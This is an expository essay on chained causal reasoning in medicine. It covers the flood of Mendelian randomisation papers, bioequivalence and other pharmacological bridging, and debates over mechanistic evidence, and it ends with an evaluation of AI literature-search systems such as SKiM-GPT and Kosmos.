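Public databases now hold the associations between genetic variants and thousands of traits. Free software can look these up and calculate the ratios, so an analysis that was once groundbreaking now takes minutes. Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025), in *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, found about 16,000 papers on the method by mid-2025. The method's share of submissions to their journal, the European Journal of Epidemiology, rose from 3.1% in 2020 to 13.0% in 2024. Pruller, Mockridge and Vousden (2025), in *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One*, count just over 6,500 papers published in 2024 and nearly 1,800 submissions to PLOS One that year.

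Hemani and colleagues reviewed about a hundred recent papers and found signs of low quality in most of them. Many gave little reason for pairing the variables they studied, and many contained clear errors of method. *The proliferation of derivative and redundant studies in endocrinology* contrasts a useful question with a useless one. People with more vitamin D have stronger bones, but they may also exercise more outdoors. A genetic study was therefore worth doing, and it found no effect of vitamin D. But doctors already know that premature menopause causes osteoporosis, so a genetic study of that link adds nothing.

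A two-step study can find a statistically significant chain through a mediator that accounts for almost none of the effect. Huang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Causality between rheumatic diseases and iron-deficiency anemia*, used public data to study whether rheumatoid arthritis causes anaemia by lowering ferritin, a protein that stores iron. They concluded that ferritin "partially mediated" the effect, but estimated that it accounted for only 0.016% of it. Doctors use low ferritin to diagnose iron deficiency, so such a small figure should have raised doubts about the analysis. The link from arthritis to anaemia was also uncertain, since only one of the three methods they used found it to be statistically significant.

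*Exploring the celecoxib–cervical cancer relationship* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting a mediator only if the effects point in the same direction and the mediator accounts for more than 5% of the total effect. This test would have excluded the ferritin result, but it does not solve the problem of searching through many candidates. *Causal effects of inflammatory cytokines on hemangioma mediated by blood metabolites* follows the same template, with immune-system proteins as X, substances in the blood as M and a benign tumour as Y.

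Suppose researchers test 100 possible causes and 1,000 possible mediators of one disease, and none of the links is real. Each link has a 5% chance of appearing significant, so a chain has a 0.25% chance of appearing significant at both links. About 250 of the 100,000 possible chains will do so, and each could become a paper with a plausible biological story. Correcting for the number of tests would remove most of these chains, but only if the researchers counted every test they ran, including the ones they did not report.

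Annual users of one popular platform rose from about 20,000 in 2020 to 150,000 in 2025, and searches per user also rose steeply. Hemani and colleagues think this may mean that people are trying combinations until something is significant. They attribute much of the growth to pressure to publish, which is especially strong in Chinese hospitals and universities, and to *paper mills*, companies that sell ready-made papers. They also warn against dismissing careful work from those hospitals and universities. Language models can now draft the whole paper, and the AI research system Kosmos has produced a genetic finding of this kind.

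Journals have responded mainly by screening papers before review:

- The European Journal of Epidemiology will not send a paper to reviewers unless the authors have completed a standard reporting checklist for Mendelian randomisation.
- PLOS One has required the same checklist since April 2024. Authors must also explain what their paper adds to earlier work and confirm the result in a second, independent dataset. Pruller and colleagues report that staff now issue nearly all the rejections, which academic editors used to handle.
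- The publisher Frontiers began to require independent validation of Mendelian randomisation studies in July 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025), it extended the rule to all studies of health datasets in May 2025.
- The Journal of Global Health published *Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, which cover studies of other open datasets too.

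*Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* argues that editors can reject many Mendelian randomization papers without sending them to reviewers. It lists five common faults: a poor research question, badly chosen variants, too little checking of the results, wrong interpretation and neglect of earlier work. A paper with these faults may be meaningless even if its calculations are correct. Software can make the calculations reliable, but someone still has to judge whether a variant affects the outcome only through the exposure, and the answer differs between research questions.

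## Reasoning from mechanism in pharmacology

Regulators regularly approve medicines whose effect on patients' health nobody has tested directly. Instead, they rely on a chain of evidence linking the medicine to something measurable in the blood, and that measurement to the patient's health. They use this approach for generic drugs, many medicines given to children and some uses of vaccines, and the FDA wants to use it more often for copies of protein drugs.

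### Generic drugs

Here X is the switch from a brand-name tablet to a generic one, M is the concentration of the drug in the blood, and Y is the effect on the patient. The manufacturer typically gives a few dozen healthy volunteers both products, some days apart, and takes blood samples for hours after each. The samples give a peak concentration and a total exposure, which is the area under the curve of concentration over time. For both measures, analysts calculate the ratio of generic to brand. The products are *bioequivalent* if the whole 90% confidence interval for each ratio lies between 80% and 125%. (The limits are symmetrical for ratios, because 1/0.8 = 1.25.)

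The 80% limit applies to the whole confidence interval, so a generic with a ratio of 88% and an interval from 79% to 98% fails. A generic that truly delivered 80% as much of the drug as the brand would pass at most one time in twenty, though people often take the rule to mean that a generic may deliver 20% less. *Comparing generic and innovator drugs* (Davit et al., 2009) reviewed 2,070 studies of generics that the FDA had approved over 12 years. Generic and brand differed on average by 4.35% in peak concentration and 3.56% in total exposure.

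This chain is unusually safe because both tablets contain the same molecule, which acts the same way once it is in the blood. Equal concentrations will therefore have equal effects, so nobody needs to know how strongly concentration affects the patient, or even in which direction. The main possible direct effect comes from inactive ingredients, such as a dye that causes an allergy.

The FDA publishes codes showing which generics pharmacists can substitute for which brands. As RAPS's *Therapeutic equivalence* explains, the codes denote bioequivalence, so they are not based on comparisons of patients' health. *Clinical Equivalence of Generic and Brand-Name Drugs Used in Cardiovascular Disease* (Kesselheim et al., 2008) reviewed 47 studies that made such comparisons, 38 of them randomised trials. The pooled difference between generic and brand was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval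 from −0.15 to 0.08. Many of the trials were small and short and measured outcomes such as heart rate, so they are better evidence against large differences than against small differences in deaths.

The best-known failure came from an unmeasured first link, from the tablet to the drug's concentration in the blood. The FDA approved a 300 mg slow-release generic of the antidepressant bupropion because the 150 mg version had passed the bioequivalence test. Some patients complained that the 300 mg tablet didn't work. In 2012 the FDA tested it, found peak concentrations about a quarter lower than with the brand, and had it taken off the market.

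### From dose to concentration to effect

When concentrations differ, the shape of the second link matters. With steady dosing, a drug's average concentration is the amount absorbed per hour divided by the *clearance*, the volume of blood the body clears of the drug per hour. Suppose a patient absorbs 24 mg a day of an invented drug for high blood pressure, which is 1 mg an hour. If the clearance is 100 litres an hour, the average concentration is 0.01 mg, or 10 micrograms, per litre.

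The *Emax equation* gives the effect E at concentration C:

E = Emax × C / (EC50 + C)

Emax is the largest effect the drug can have, and EC50 is the concentration that produces half of it. If Emax is 40 mmHg and EC50 is 10 micrograms per litre, the predicted fall in blood pressure at a concentration of 10 micrograms per litre is 40 × 10/(10 + 10) = 20 mmHg.

The table shows how much the effect changes if the true concentration is 20% higher than predicted, perhaps because the patient clears the drug more slowly than expected. It also covers a drug with a steeper curve, for which C and EC50 in the equation are both cubed.

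| Predicted concentration | Predicted effect, ordinary curve | Change in effect | Predicted effect, steep curve | Change in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.3 mmHg | +12.5% | 4.4 mmHg | +60% |
| 10 | 20.0 mmHg | +9% | 20.0 mmHg | +27% |
| 50 | 33.3 mmHg | +3% | 39.7 mmHg | +0.3% |

For small errors, the percentage error in the effect is the percentage error in the concentration multiplied by *n* × (1 − E/Emax), where *n* is the power in the equation (1 for the ordinary curve and 3 for the steep one). On the ordinary curve, percentage errors always shrink, and they almost disappear near the top. On the steep curve, they grow at low concentrations and shrink at high ones.

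When a drug's benefit is near the top of its curve, errors in concentration change the benefit little, but they can still change side effects substantially. Suppose the same drug has a side effect with an ordinary curve and an EC50 of 500. At a concentration of 50, a 20% error changes the blood-pressure effect by 3% and the side effect by 18%. This is why regulators set tighter limits, roughly 90% to 111%, for generics of drugs whose harmful concentrations are close to the useful ones.

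The curve also makes it unsafe to predict the average effect from the average concentration. If half the patients have a concentration of 2 and the other half 18, the average is 10, which predicts a fall of 20 mmHg. The patients' average fall on the ordinary curve is 16.2 mmHg.

### Children

Trials in children are slow and hard to recruit for, so regulators often use adult results. Under the international guideline ICH E11A, adopted in 2024, the use of adult results depends on how similar adults and children are in the disease, the way the drug behaves in the body, and the response to treatment. If all three are similar enough, companies can measure concentrations in children, choose a dose that matches the adult concentration, and take the effect of that concentration from adult trials. If the similarity is doubtful, they also need some evidence of efficacy in children, up to a full trial.

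The first link needs new measurements because children do not clear drugs in proportion to their weight. A common starting assumption is that clearance varies with weight to the power 0.75. By that rule, a 20 kg child has 39% of the clearance of a 70 kg adult, but only 29% of the weight. Scaling the adult dose of 24 mg by weight gives 6.9 mg, which produces a concentration of 7.3 instead of 10 and, on the ordinary curve, an effect about 16% too small. The child would need 9.4 mg to reach the adult concentration. The rule fails in babies, whose livers and kidneys are still maturing, so companies also have to take blood samples from children.

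The second link assumes that the effect of a given drug concentration transports from adults to children, and how far this assumption can be trusted depends on the disease. In 2015 the FDA began to accept adult evidence that a drug works against focal seizures, which start in one part of the brain, as evidence that it works in children aged four and over. In earlier trials of several epilepsy drugs, similar concentrations had reduced seizures by similar amounts in adults and children. In depression, however, Howick and colleagues point out that even the most effective antidepressants for adults have doubtful effects in children, so matching concentrations would have predicted a benefit that may not exist.

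Regulators usually want some check even when they extrapolate. Dunne and colleagues (2011) looked at 166 products that companies had studied in children at the FDA's request. The agency extrapolated efficacy from adults for 137 of them, and in all but 24 of those cases it also had some evidence of efficacy in children.

### Copies of protein drugs

A *biosimilar* is a close copy of a drug made by living cells, such as an antibody. These molecules are large and vary slightly from batch to batch, so the copy is never identical to the original, and the argument that generics are safe is weaker for biosimilars. Companies have therefore usually run a *comparative efficacy study*, a trial that compares the copy with the original in patients.

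In October 2025 the FDA proposed dropping this trial in most cases. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study requirements for most biosimilars*, lists three conditions:

- Both products come from cloned cells, are highly pure, and laboratory methods can describe them well.
- Researchers generally understand how the original's measurable properties relate to its clinical effect, and laboratory tests can compare those properties.
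- A study comparing concentrations in people is feasible and clinically relevant.

The FDA argues that modern laboratory tests detect differences between products more reliably than efficacy trials do. This is plausible because doctors often give doses near the top of the Emax curve, where a copy that was 20% less potent would have almost the same effect. A trial of a few hundred patients could easily miss the difference.

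The third condition excludes some products. Mondaq's *New FDA guidance could speed biosimilar approvals and cut costs* gives the example of eye injections. These act where the doctor injects them, so the concentration in the blood (M) is a poor guide to the concentration in the eye. M is therefore not on the path from X to Y.

The FDA received 23 comments on the draft, according to RAPS (2026). Groups representing biosimilar makers largely supported it. The trade association for companies that develop new drugs wanted to keep efficacy trials for complex products, such as antibodies that bind several targets. Both sides have a financial interest in whether these trials are required.

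The FDA's commissioner expected a final version of *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025) within three to six months, but in March 2026 the document was still marked as a draft and "not for implementation". That month the agency moved to withdraw its 2015 guidance on the same subject, which no longer reflects the agency's approach, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA releases updated guidance on biosimilar development*. In August 2026 the South Korean journalist Ahn Da-ha (2026) reported that the FDA was moving towards requiring efficacy trials only where there is a scientific need.

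### Vaccines

Researchers can run a *bridging study* to find out whether a vaccine protects a group that no efficacy trial has covered. They vaccinate people in the new group, measure their antibodies and compare the levels with those of people an earlier trial showed to be protected. Here X is the vaccine, M is the antibody level and Y is the disease.

In *Immune correlates analysis of the mRNA-1273 COVID-19 vaccine efficacy clinical trial*, Gilbert, Montefiori and colleagues (2021) studied the second link using Moderna's trial, in which the vaccine reduced cases of COVID-19 by about 94%. They compared antibodies in 1,005 vaccinated people who stayed well with antibodies in vaccinated people who fell ill (46 in the analysis of blood taken on day 29, and 36 in the analysis for day 57). Their main measure was a *titre*, which reflects how far someone's blood serum can be diluted and still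 neutralise half of the virus in a laboratory test.

| Titre on day 57 | Estimated efficacy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Undetectable | 51% (−51 to 83) |
| 10 | 78% (54 to 89) |
| 100 | 91% (87 to 94) |
| 1,000 | 96% (94 to 98) |

Antibody levels were not experimentally assigned, so their link to vaccine efficacy is an association. Someone with a weak immune system might have few antibodies and also be vulnerable for other reasons. When Gilbert and colleagues assumed a hidden confounder of a prespecified size, efficacy rose only from 90% at an undetectable titre to 96% at 1,000. Animal experiments give better evidence of causation, since antibodies from vaccinated monkeys protected unvaccinated hamsters.

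Gilbert and colleagues also estimated how much of the protection passed through antibodies. Since most people had detectable antibodies by day 57, they used the titre on day 29, the day of the second dose, when 18% still had none detectable. The day-29 titre accounted for 68.5% of the efficacy (interval 58.5% to 78.4%), measured on a logarithmic scale. Efficacy of 92% means that vaccinated people have 0.08 times the usual risk, which is roughly 0.18 × 0.44. The day-29 antibodies account for the factor of 0.18 and everything else for the factor of 0.44, so removing only those antibodies would reduce efficacy from 92% to about 56%.

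The remaining third looks like a direct effect, but some of it may be an artefact of the antibody test. With a stricter titre, based on neutralising 80% of the virus, twice as many people had undetectable levels, and the share of the effect through antibodies was only 48.5%. A test that misses low levels of M will make part of the effect through M look direct.

Full mediation matters less in bridging than in most chains. If children get the same vaccine as adults, they probably also get whatever protection it gives by routes other than the mediator. Gilbert and colleagues therefore have most confidence in bridging the same vaccine to new groups or new doses over a few months. They have less confidence in bridging to new variants of the virus or predicting long-term protection, and least in bridging to a different type of vaccine. In one encouraging but imprecise comparison between types,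 efficacy reached 90% at a titre of 83 for Moderna's vaccine and 140 for AstraZeneca's.

A later trial in young children showed how the second link can change. Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of mRNA-1273 Vaccine in Children 6 Months to 5 Years of Age*, found antibody levels at least as high as those of young adults in the original trial. But efficacy was only 51% in children under two and 37% in those aged two to five, because the omicron variant was now spreading and evaded the antibodies that the vaccine produced. Adults were also less well protected against omicron, so the lower efficacy was not due to the children's immune systems. Gilbert and colleagues had estimated the relationship between titre and protection almost entirely from cases involving viruses close to the vaccine strain.

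### From a target to a disease

New drugs depend on longer chains of reasoning. A company chooses a *target*, usually a protein, because changing it should alter a biological pathway, and altering the pathway should relieve a disease. Because the drug is new, there are no earlier trials of the same molecule to provide evidence for the second link.

Pfizer's drug PF-04457845 shows how such a chain can fail even when its first link holds. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances, which relieve pain in animals. Huggins and colleagues (2012) tested it in people with painful arthritis of the knee. It blocked more than 96% of the enzyme's activity and raised levels of the substances, but it relieved pain no better than a placebo. Naproxen, an ordinary painkiller, did relieve pain in the same trial, so the trial could have detected a benefit. The chain therefore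 failed between the raised levels and pain relief.

*Quantitative systems pharmacology* tries to anticipate such failures by writing the whole pathway as equations. Modellers usually proceed as follows:

1. Draw the relevant molecules, cells and organs, with arrows for what produces, removes or regulates what.
2. Write an equation for how fast each quantity changes. For a substance M, the simplest is: rate of change = production − removal rate × M.
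3. Take the numbers in the equations from laboratory work and earlier trials, and adjust the uncertain ones until the model reproduces known results.
4. Vary those numbers to create many *virtual patients*, and keep the ones whose simulated results resemble real patients' results.
5. Simulate the new drug in them.

Suppose enzyme A makes 60% of a harmful substance and enzyme B makes 40%. A drug that blocks 90% of A should reduce the substance by 54%. But if the body responds by increasing B's output by half, the reduction is only 34%. Someone reasoning from the pathway diagram could easily miss this increase, but a model that includes it will give the right figure.

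Different models can fit the same data. The substance would also fall by 34% if A made only 38% of it and the body did not respond at all. Assuming A's output stays the same, the first model predicts that a drug blocking 90% of B would cause a 36% reduction, while the second predicts 56%. Testing the models on the data used to fit them cannot show which is right. Good validation therefore means predicting the result of a trial that was not used to build the model, ideally one of a drug that acts at a different point in the pathway. Even then, a correct prediction supports the model only for the parts of the pathway that the trial disturbed.

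Regulators have found such models useful for narrower questions. When the FDA reviewed a parathyroid hormone treatment in 2014, its staff used a published model of calcium and bone to examine the dosing schedule. The results suggested that smaller, more frequent doses might reduce the loss of calcium in urine. The agency used this finding to help decide what to test, not as proof, and asked the company for a trial of other schedules.

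### How often a sound mechanism fails

Every drug that reaches late trials has a mechanism that its developers find convincing. In *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development and Publication of Trial Results*, Hwang and colleagues (2016) followed 640 new drugs that entered such trials. Of these, 344 failed, including 195 (about 30% of all the drugs) that did not work well enough, even though smaller trials had already removed many weaker candidates. In *Phase II and phase III failures: 2013–2015*, Harrison (2016) also covered mid-stage trials and attributed 52% of failures with a known cause to lack of efficacy and 24% to safety.

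Not all of these failures disprove a mechanism. Morgan and colleagues (2012) reviewed 44 mid-stage programmes at Pfizer and found that in 43% of the failures, nobody could tell whether the trial had tested the mechanism properly. The drug might not have reached the right tissue, or too little of it might have bound to the target. The failure could therefore lie in the first link, leaving the second untested.

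Drugs are more likely to be approved when genetic evidence links their target to the disease. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) covers more than 29,000 pairings of a drug target with a disease. A pairing had genetic support if variation in the gene for the target was associated with the same or a similar disease. Drugs with this support were 2.6 times as likely to get from first trials in people to approval as drugs without it. The ratio was 3.7 when the support came from inherited diseases caused by a single gene. The ratio also increased with researchers' confidence about which gene was responsible.

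Drugs with genetic support probably succeed more often because a variant that changes the target throughout life provides evidence on the link from target to disease, as in Mendelian randomisation. But if 10% of drugs without such support succeed, a ratio of 2.6 means that 26% of drugs with it succeed and about three in four still fail. Success here means approval, which may itself rest on a surrogate endpoint.

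### Is a mechanism evidence that a treatment works?

Evidence-based medicine began in the early 1990s partly as a reaction against reasoning from mechanisms. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) defends such reasoning within limits, but presents the objection that experts too easily believe they understand the whole mechanism. Doctors once advised putting babies to sleep on their stomachs, partly so that they would not choke on vomit, and this increased cot deaths. A large randomised trial measures the net effect of every route from X to Y, including those nobody has thought of. Rankings of evidence therefore put trials at or near the top and mechanistic studies at the bottom.

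In *The state of mechanistic research in the evidence‐based medicine era*, Berg, Durrer and colleagues (2025) accept this ranking for decisions about patients but deny that it measures scientific worth. They note that trials in patients are rarely suited to showing how a treatment works. They propose judging mechanistic claims by *triangulation*, which means comparing results from several methods with unrelated weaknesses, ideally with biases in opposite directions. If experiments in cell cultures, animals and human volunteers all produce the same result, an error peculiar to one method is unlikely to explain it. Triangulation is a good way to test a single link, but it doesn't show that the links cover every route to the outcome.

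Howick, Glasziou and Aronson gave a qualified defence of reasoning from mechanisms in *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010). They accept a chain as evidence that a treatment works if good evidence supports every step from the treatment to an outcome that patients care about, and if the reasoning takes into account that mechanisms are complex and work only with some probability. Each uncertain step lowers the share of patients in whom the whole chain works. Because mechanisms are complex, the treatment may also set off other mechanisms, as the heart-rhythm drugs did.

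Few new drugs meet these conditions well, but generic drugs do, because the chain is short and any side mechanism of the molecule is the same for the generic and the brand-name tablet.

Solomon, who used the oestrogen case to criticise mechanistic reasoning, thinks that even this concedes too much. Auker-Howlett and Wilde explain that, in her view, strong evidence that each mechanism operates may be no evidence that the treatment works. She argues that learning more about cystic fibrosis mainly showed researchers how complicated it was. She would use mechanisms only to propose treatments, and leave trials to judge them. But Solomon also says that knowing more about mechanisms makes accurate predictions more likely. Anything that does so is evidence in the ordinary sense, even if it is weak and nobody can certify the chain as complete. Genetic support for a drug's target is therefore a reason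 to run a trial, though not to prescribe the drug.

Evidence about mechanisms can count more strongly against a treatment than for it. Turner (2017), in *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position*, discusses the committee's report on homeopathy, whose remedies are often so dilute that none of the original substance remains. The committee found the proposed mechanism scientifically implausible but gave this little weight, because some treatments worked before anyone knew how. Turner replies that not knowing a mechanism differs from having good reason to think that none could exist. Predicting a benefit requires knowing how all the routes from treatment to outcome combine, whereas good evidence that no route exists is enough to doubt the benefit. The argument applies to the supposed active ingredient, and a patient may still feel better because of a placebo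 effect.

### Requiring both mechanism and correlation

Williamson and Federica Russo proposed in 2007 that a causal claim in medicine normally needs evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, since a correlation alone might come from confounding, bias or chance, and other mechanisms might outweigh the one identified. Jones and colleagues, who include Williamson, add that the mechanism must be able to explain the size of the correlation. By that standard, sodium reduction alone could not explain the result of the Chinese salt substitute trial, where blood pressure fell much further than the chain through sodium predicted.

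Supporters of combining trials with evidence of mechanism compare the combination to reinforced concrete, in which steel resists tension and concrete resists compression. Auker-Howlett and Wilde give an example from hepatitis C, a virus that multiplies quickly. When patients were injected with the antiviral protein interferon three times a week, its concentration was too low to be useful for about two days a week. Attaching a polymer to the protein keeps it in the body longer. In trials, more patients cleared the virus with the modified version, and the known mechanism made it more credible that the modification was the cause.

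A pure chain does not meet this requirement because it includes a mechanism but no observed correlation between X and Y. Supporters and critics of evidence-based medicine therefore agree that a chained estimate alone does not normally establish an effect. They disagree mainly about what mechanisms add once somebody has studied X and Y together.

Critics think that relying on mechanisms adds opportunities for bias. The philosopher Alex Broadbent calls discovering a mechanism "a good goal, but a lousy method". Howick argues that giving mechanisms more weight would help drug companies promote products that trials do not support. Andreoletti and Teira argue that a rule such as "approve after two positive trials" is harder to manipulate than a judgement about whether a mechanism is well established. Sung and Holman cite the approval of aducanumab.

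Jones and colleagues reply that requiring both kinds of evidence makes approval harder, not easier. The heart-rhythm drugs would have failed this standard too, because no trial had shown that patients taking them lived longer. The same argument applies to aducanumab, whose two trials gave conflicting results on whether patients benefited. Jones and colleagues add that "mechanistic study" describes a study's subject, not how well it was conducted, since a randomised trial can also investigate a mechanism. Reviewers can check mechanistic studies for bias like any others, and including all the relevant ones makes it harder to select only the studies they favour.

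This answers the charge that the thesis lowers standards, but critics can also object that it sets them too high, since doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Supporters can reply that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, and that a very good trial can supply this by ruling out other explanations for the correlation. But then the requirement for evidence of a mechanism matters mostly when trials are weak.

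Many trials of COVID-19 treatments were weak. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* (2022) argues that when researchers test many drugs at once, or design their trials poorly, claims of benefit should also need support from evidence about mechanisms. Hydroxychloroquine stopped the virus in monkey kidney cells, and some early studies in patients looked promising. But the virus can enter human lung cells by a route that the drug does not block, and laboratory tests in such cells found no benefit. The large British RECOVERY trial then found that 27% of patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those given usual care. The lung-cell tests could not have predicted the death rate, but they were a good reason to doubt the early studies.

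Maziarz (2023), in *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice*, rejects a single standard of evidence and argues that different kinds of evidence justify different decisions. An association from an observational study can justify a prediction about who will fall ill, laboratory evidence can justify interfering with a known mechanism, and a randomised trial can justify a treatment meant to change an outcome. This view fits how regulators treat antibodies and drug concentrations, which they trust for some decisions but not others. The view is less helpful for new drugs, because a doctor who interferes with a mechanism usually hopes to change an outcome as well.

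## What AI systems do when they chain published findings

In the chains described so far, people chose the links and decided how to combine them. AI systems now do both, and they can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a system concludes that salt warnings on menus lower blood pressure by 0.17 mmHg. It makes a *link error* if it misreads how much the warnings reduce salt intake. It makes a *composition error* if it has both links right but combining them gives the wrong answer, perhaps because the warnings mainly influence diners whose blood pressure barely responds to salt. It makes a *labelling error* if it reports the 0.17 mmHg as a trial result, even if the estimate is correct.

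### Swanson's undiscovered connections

In the 1980s, Don Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers and toes turn white and numb in the cold. He combined two findings that nobody had connected. Some papers described Raynaud's patients with unusually viscous blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Swanson founded the field of *literature-based discovery*, which looks for more such connections, and *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* traces today's AI hypothesis generators back to this field.

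In Swanson's *A-B-C search*, a researcher starts with a term A, such as a disease, and collects the terms B that often appear in papers about it. The researcher then looks for terms C that often appear with B but never with A. Each C is a possible treatment or cause that nobody has studied. In the Raynaud's case, A is the syndrome (Y), B is blood viscosity (M) and C is fish oil (X).

In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) tested the prediction by randomly assigning 32 patients to fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease, to tolerate cold for longer, but it did not help those whose Raynaud's came from another disease. The type of Raynaud's therefore seems to be an effect modifier, though the groups were very small.

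Swanson also connected magnesium deficiency with migraine, and later clinical trials had conflicting results. In *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996), Peikert and colleagues found that attacks became 42% less frequent on magnesium and 16% less frequent on a placebo. In *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine*, published the same year, Pfaffenrath and colleagues reported that about 29% of patients responded in both the magnesium and placebo groups. *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), by Elicit, which sells an AI tool for searching papers, overstates this evidence by reporting that clinical trials supported the idea.

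Programs later automated the search. *Serial KinderMiner (SKiM) discovers and annotates biomedical knowledge* describes a program that searches the abstracts in PubMed, the main database of medical papers. SKiM tests whether two terms appear in the same abstracts more often than expected by chance. Suppose that 3,000 of 30 million abstracts mention Raynaud's and 30,000 mention blood viscosity. If the terms were unrelated, about three abstracts would mention both. Finding 60 would be strong evidence that the terms are related.

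But related terms do not necessarily refer to a cause and its effect. A paper reporting that fish oil has no effect on blood viscosity would raise the count as much as one reporting a large effect. The count also doesn't distinguish increases from decreases, so a substance that makes blood more viscous could rank as highly as fish oil. Some matches are about the wrong subject, because "AHR" can mean a gene or an "adjusted hazard ratio".

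Co-occurrence also makes these programs hard to evaluate. Elicit explains that researchers have mostly checked whether a new program can rediscover Swanson's few examples. The main alternative is to run the program on papers published up to some year, then count a predicted pair as correct if later papers mention both terms. A prediction can therefore be counted as correct even when the later paper reports a trial that found it was false.

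The field's best-known recent success is baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Early in 2020, the company BenevolentAI searched its map of the medical literature for drugs that might treat COVID-19. It chose baricitinib partly because the drug blocks a protein that may help the virus enter cells. In the RECOVERY trial, 12% of patients assigned to baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those on usual care. Baricitinib also reduces inflammation, another effect BenevolentAI had looked for, so the trial confirms that the drug helps but not that it works by keeping the virus out of cells. Elicit acknowledges that few literature-based discoveries have reached trials.

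### A language model as judge

Freeman, Millikin and colleagues (2025), in *SKiM-GPT*, added language models to the search. The user writes a hypothesis with blanks, such as "this drug treats this disease through its effect on this gene", and the system then works in three steps:

1. SKiM fills in the blanks and retrieves the abstracts that mention each pair of terms.
2. A small language model discards irrelevant abstracts.
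3. A larger model reads the rest and scores the hypothesis from −2 (strongly refuted) to +2 (strongly supported), giving its reasons.

Four experts scored 14 hypotheses from the same abstracts. The system's typical score pointed in the same direction as the experts' for 13 hypotheses without the relevance filter and for all 14 with it. All four experts were among the paper's authors, and two had chosen the hypotheses.

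This test measures whether the system reads abstracts as experts do, so it mainly tests for link errors. Neither the experts nor the system had to determine whether a drug works. SKiM also retrieves abstracts that mention the drug and the disease together, so a high score may come from direct evidence rather than a chain.

A second test has the same limitation. The researchers judged that SKiM-GPT had correctly classified 19 of the 20 drug-gene combinations that SKiM ranked highest for breast cancer, but most of these were known treatments. The system did correctly reject the claim that fulvestrant works through the gene CDK4. Fulvestrant is a breast cancer drug, but doctors often give it with drugs that block CDK4, which probably explains why the terms appear together.

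In another experiment, Freeman and colleagues wrote fake abstracts about 20 approved breast cancer drugs. Without any abstracts, the model usually gave the highest score to the claim that a drug helps patients, evidently from memory. When the fake abstracts reported that the drugs made no difference, it endorsed that conclusion instead. A system should follow the evidence it retrieves, but one that follows it this closely will also repeat any mistake in the papers.

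SKiM-GPT read 159 abstracts in about 14 minutes for $9, while a person needed more than eight hours. The low cost makes the tool useful but also makes it easy to test thousands of chains and report only the few that look convincing, as has happened with genetic studies.

### Kosmos

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a more ambitious system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a question. It works for up to 12 hours, and on average reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. Each statement in the reports it produces cites a paper or an analysis.

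The researchers asked experts to judge 102 statements from three reports, using a method that depended on the type of statement. The counts in the last column follow from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | What the experts did | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Tried to reproduce the result | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Checked the claim against published papers | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
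| Interpretation, combining results or ideas | Assumed that the background was correct and judged whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

The experts assumed that the background was correct, so mistakes in earlier statements can't explain the low score for interpretations. Kosmos therefore seems worse at drawing conclusions than at collecting the material for them. Mitchener and colleagues think this is because it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

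The gap does not measure how often Kosmos combines two causal links unsoundly. Nineteen statements are too few for a precise figure (the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 77%), and many of them may not have been chains. In one that an expert rejected, Kosmos had found that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of brain fat in chilled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm, and suggested that the brain had remodelled its membranes to cope with the cold. The expert replied that the difference might be too small to matter, and that untreated mice fell in between. Kosmos had overinterpreted one small result rather than multiplied two links that do not combine.

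The figure also doesn't measure how often a complete argument is right. A conclusion might need one result from data, one from the literature and one inference. If errors at each step are independent, all three would be sound about 41% of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579). This is a rough estimate, and systems newer than Kosmos, which dates from November 2025, may do better.

One of the paper's seven featured findings concerns SOD2, an antioxidant enzyme. Kosmos used Mendelian randomisation to test whether SOD2 in the blood (X) affects scarring of the heart (Y). It had data on how genetic variants affect blood levels of many proteins and how they affect T1, a heart-scan measurement that rises with scarring. Variants that raise SOD2 were associated with lower T1, so Kosmos inferred that SOD2 reduces scarring.

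Human analysts with the same data got nearly the same estimate (−0.258, against −0.231 from Kosmos). Both analyses found 32 proteins with significant effects, and 31 were the same. This agreement makes a serious mistake in the arithmetic unlikely, but both analyses relied on the same assumptions:

- **The variants affect T1 only through SOD2.** A second route would bias both estimates in the same way.
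- **T1 represents scarring.** It also rises when the heart muscle is swollen.
- **The blood level represents the enzyme where it acts.** SOD2 normally works inside cells, so its blood level could mislead, as it did for the antioxidant enzyme that Haycock and colleagues discussed.

Kosmos also suggested that a variant might change SOD2 levels by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule regulates the enzyme's production. The researchers checked current databases and found no predicted site at that position. They write in the text that SOD2 "may causally reduce" scarring, but in the heading they call it a "driver" of scarring, which suggests the opposite. They report that laboratory tests have begun.

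Another finding is missing a middle step. Enzymes called flippases keep a fat molecule on the inner side of a cell's membrane. If the molecule appears on the outside, it signals immune cells in the brain to eat the cell. In ageing mice, Kosmos found that flippase genes became less active in neurons that Alzheimer's disease attacks early, while genes for eating cells became more active in the immune cells. It proposed that the loss of flippases exposes the molecule, causing the immune cells to eat the neurons.

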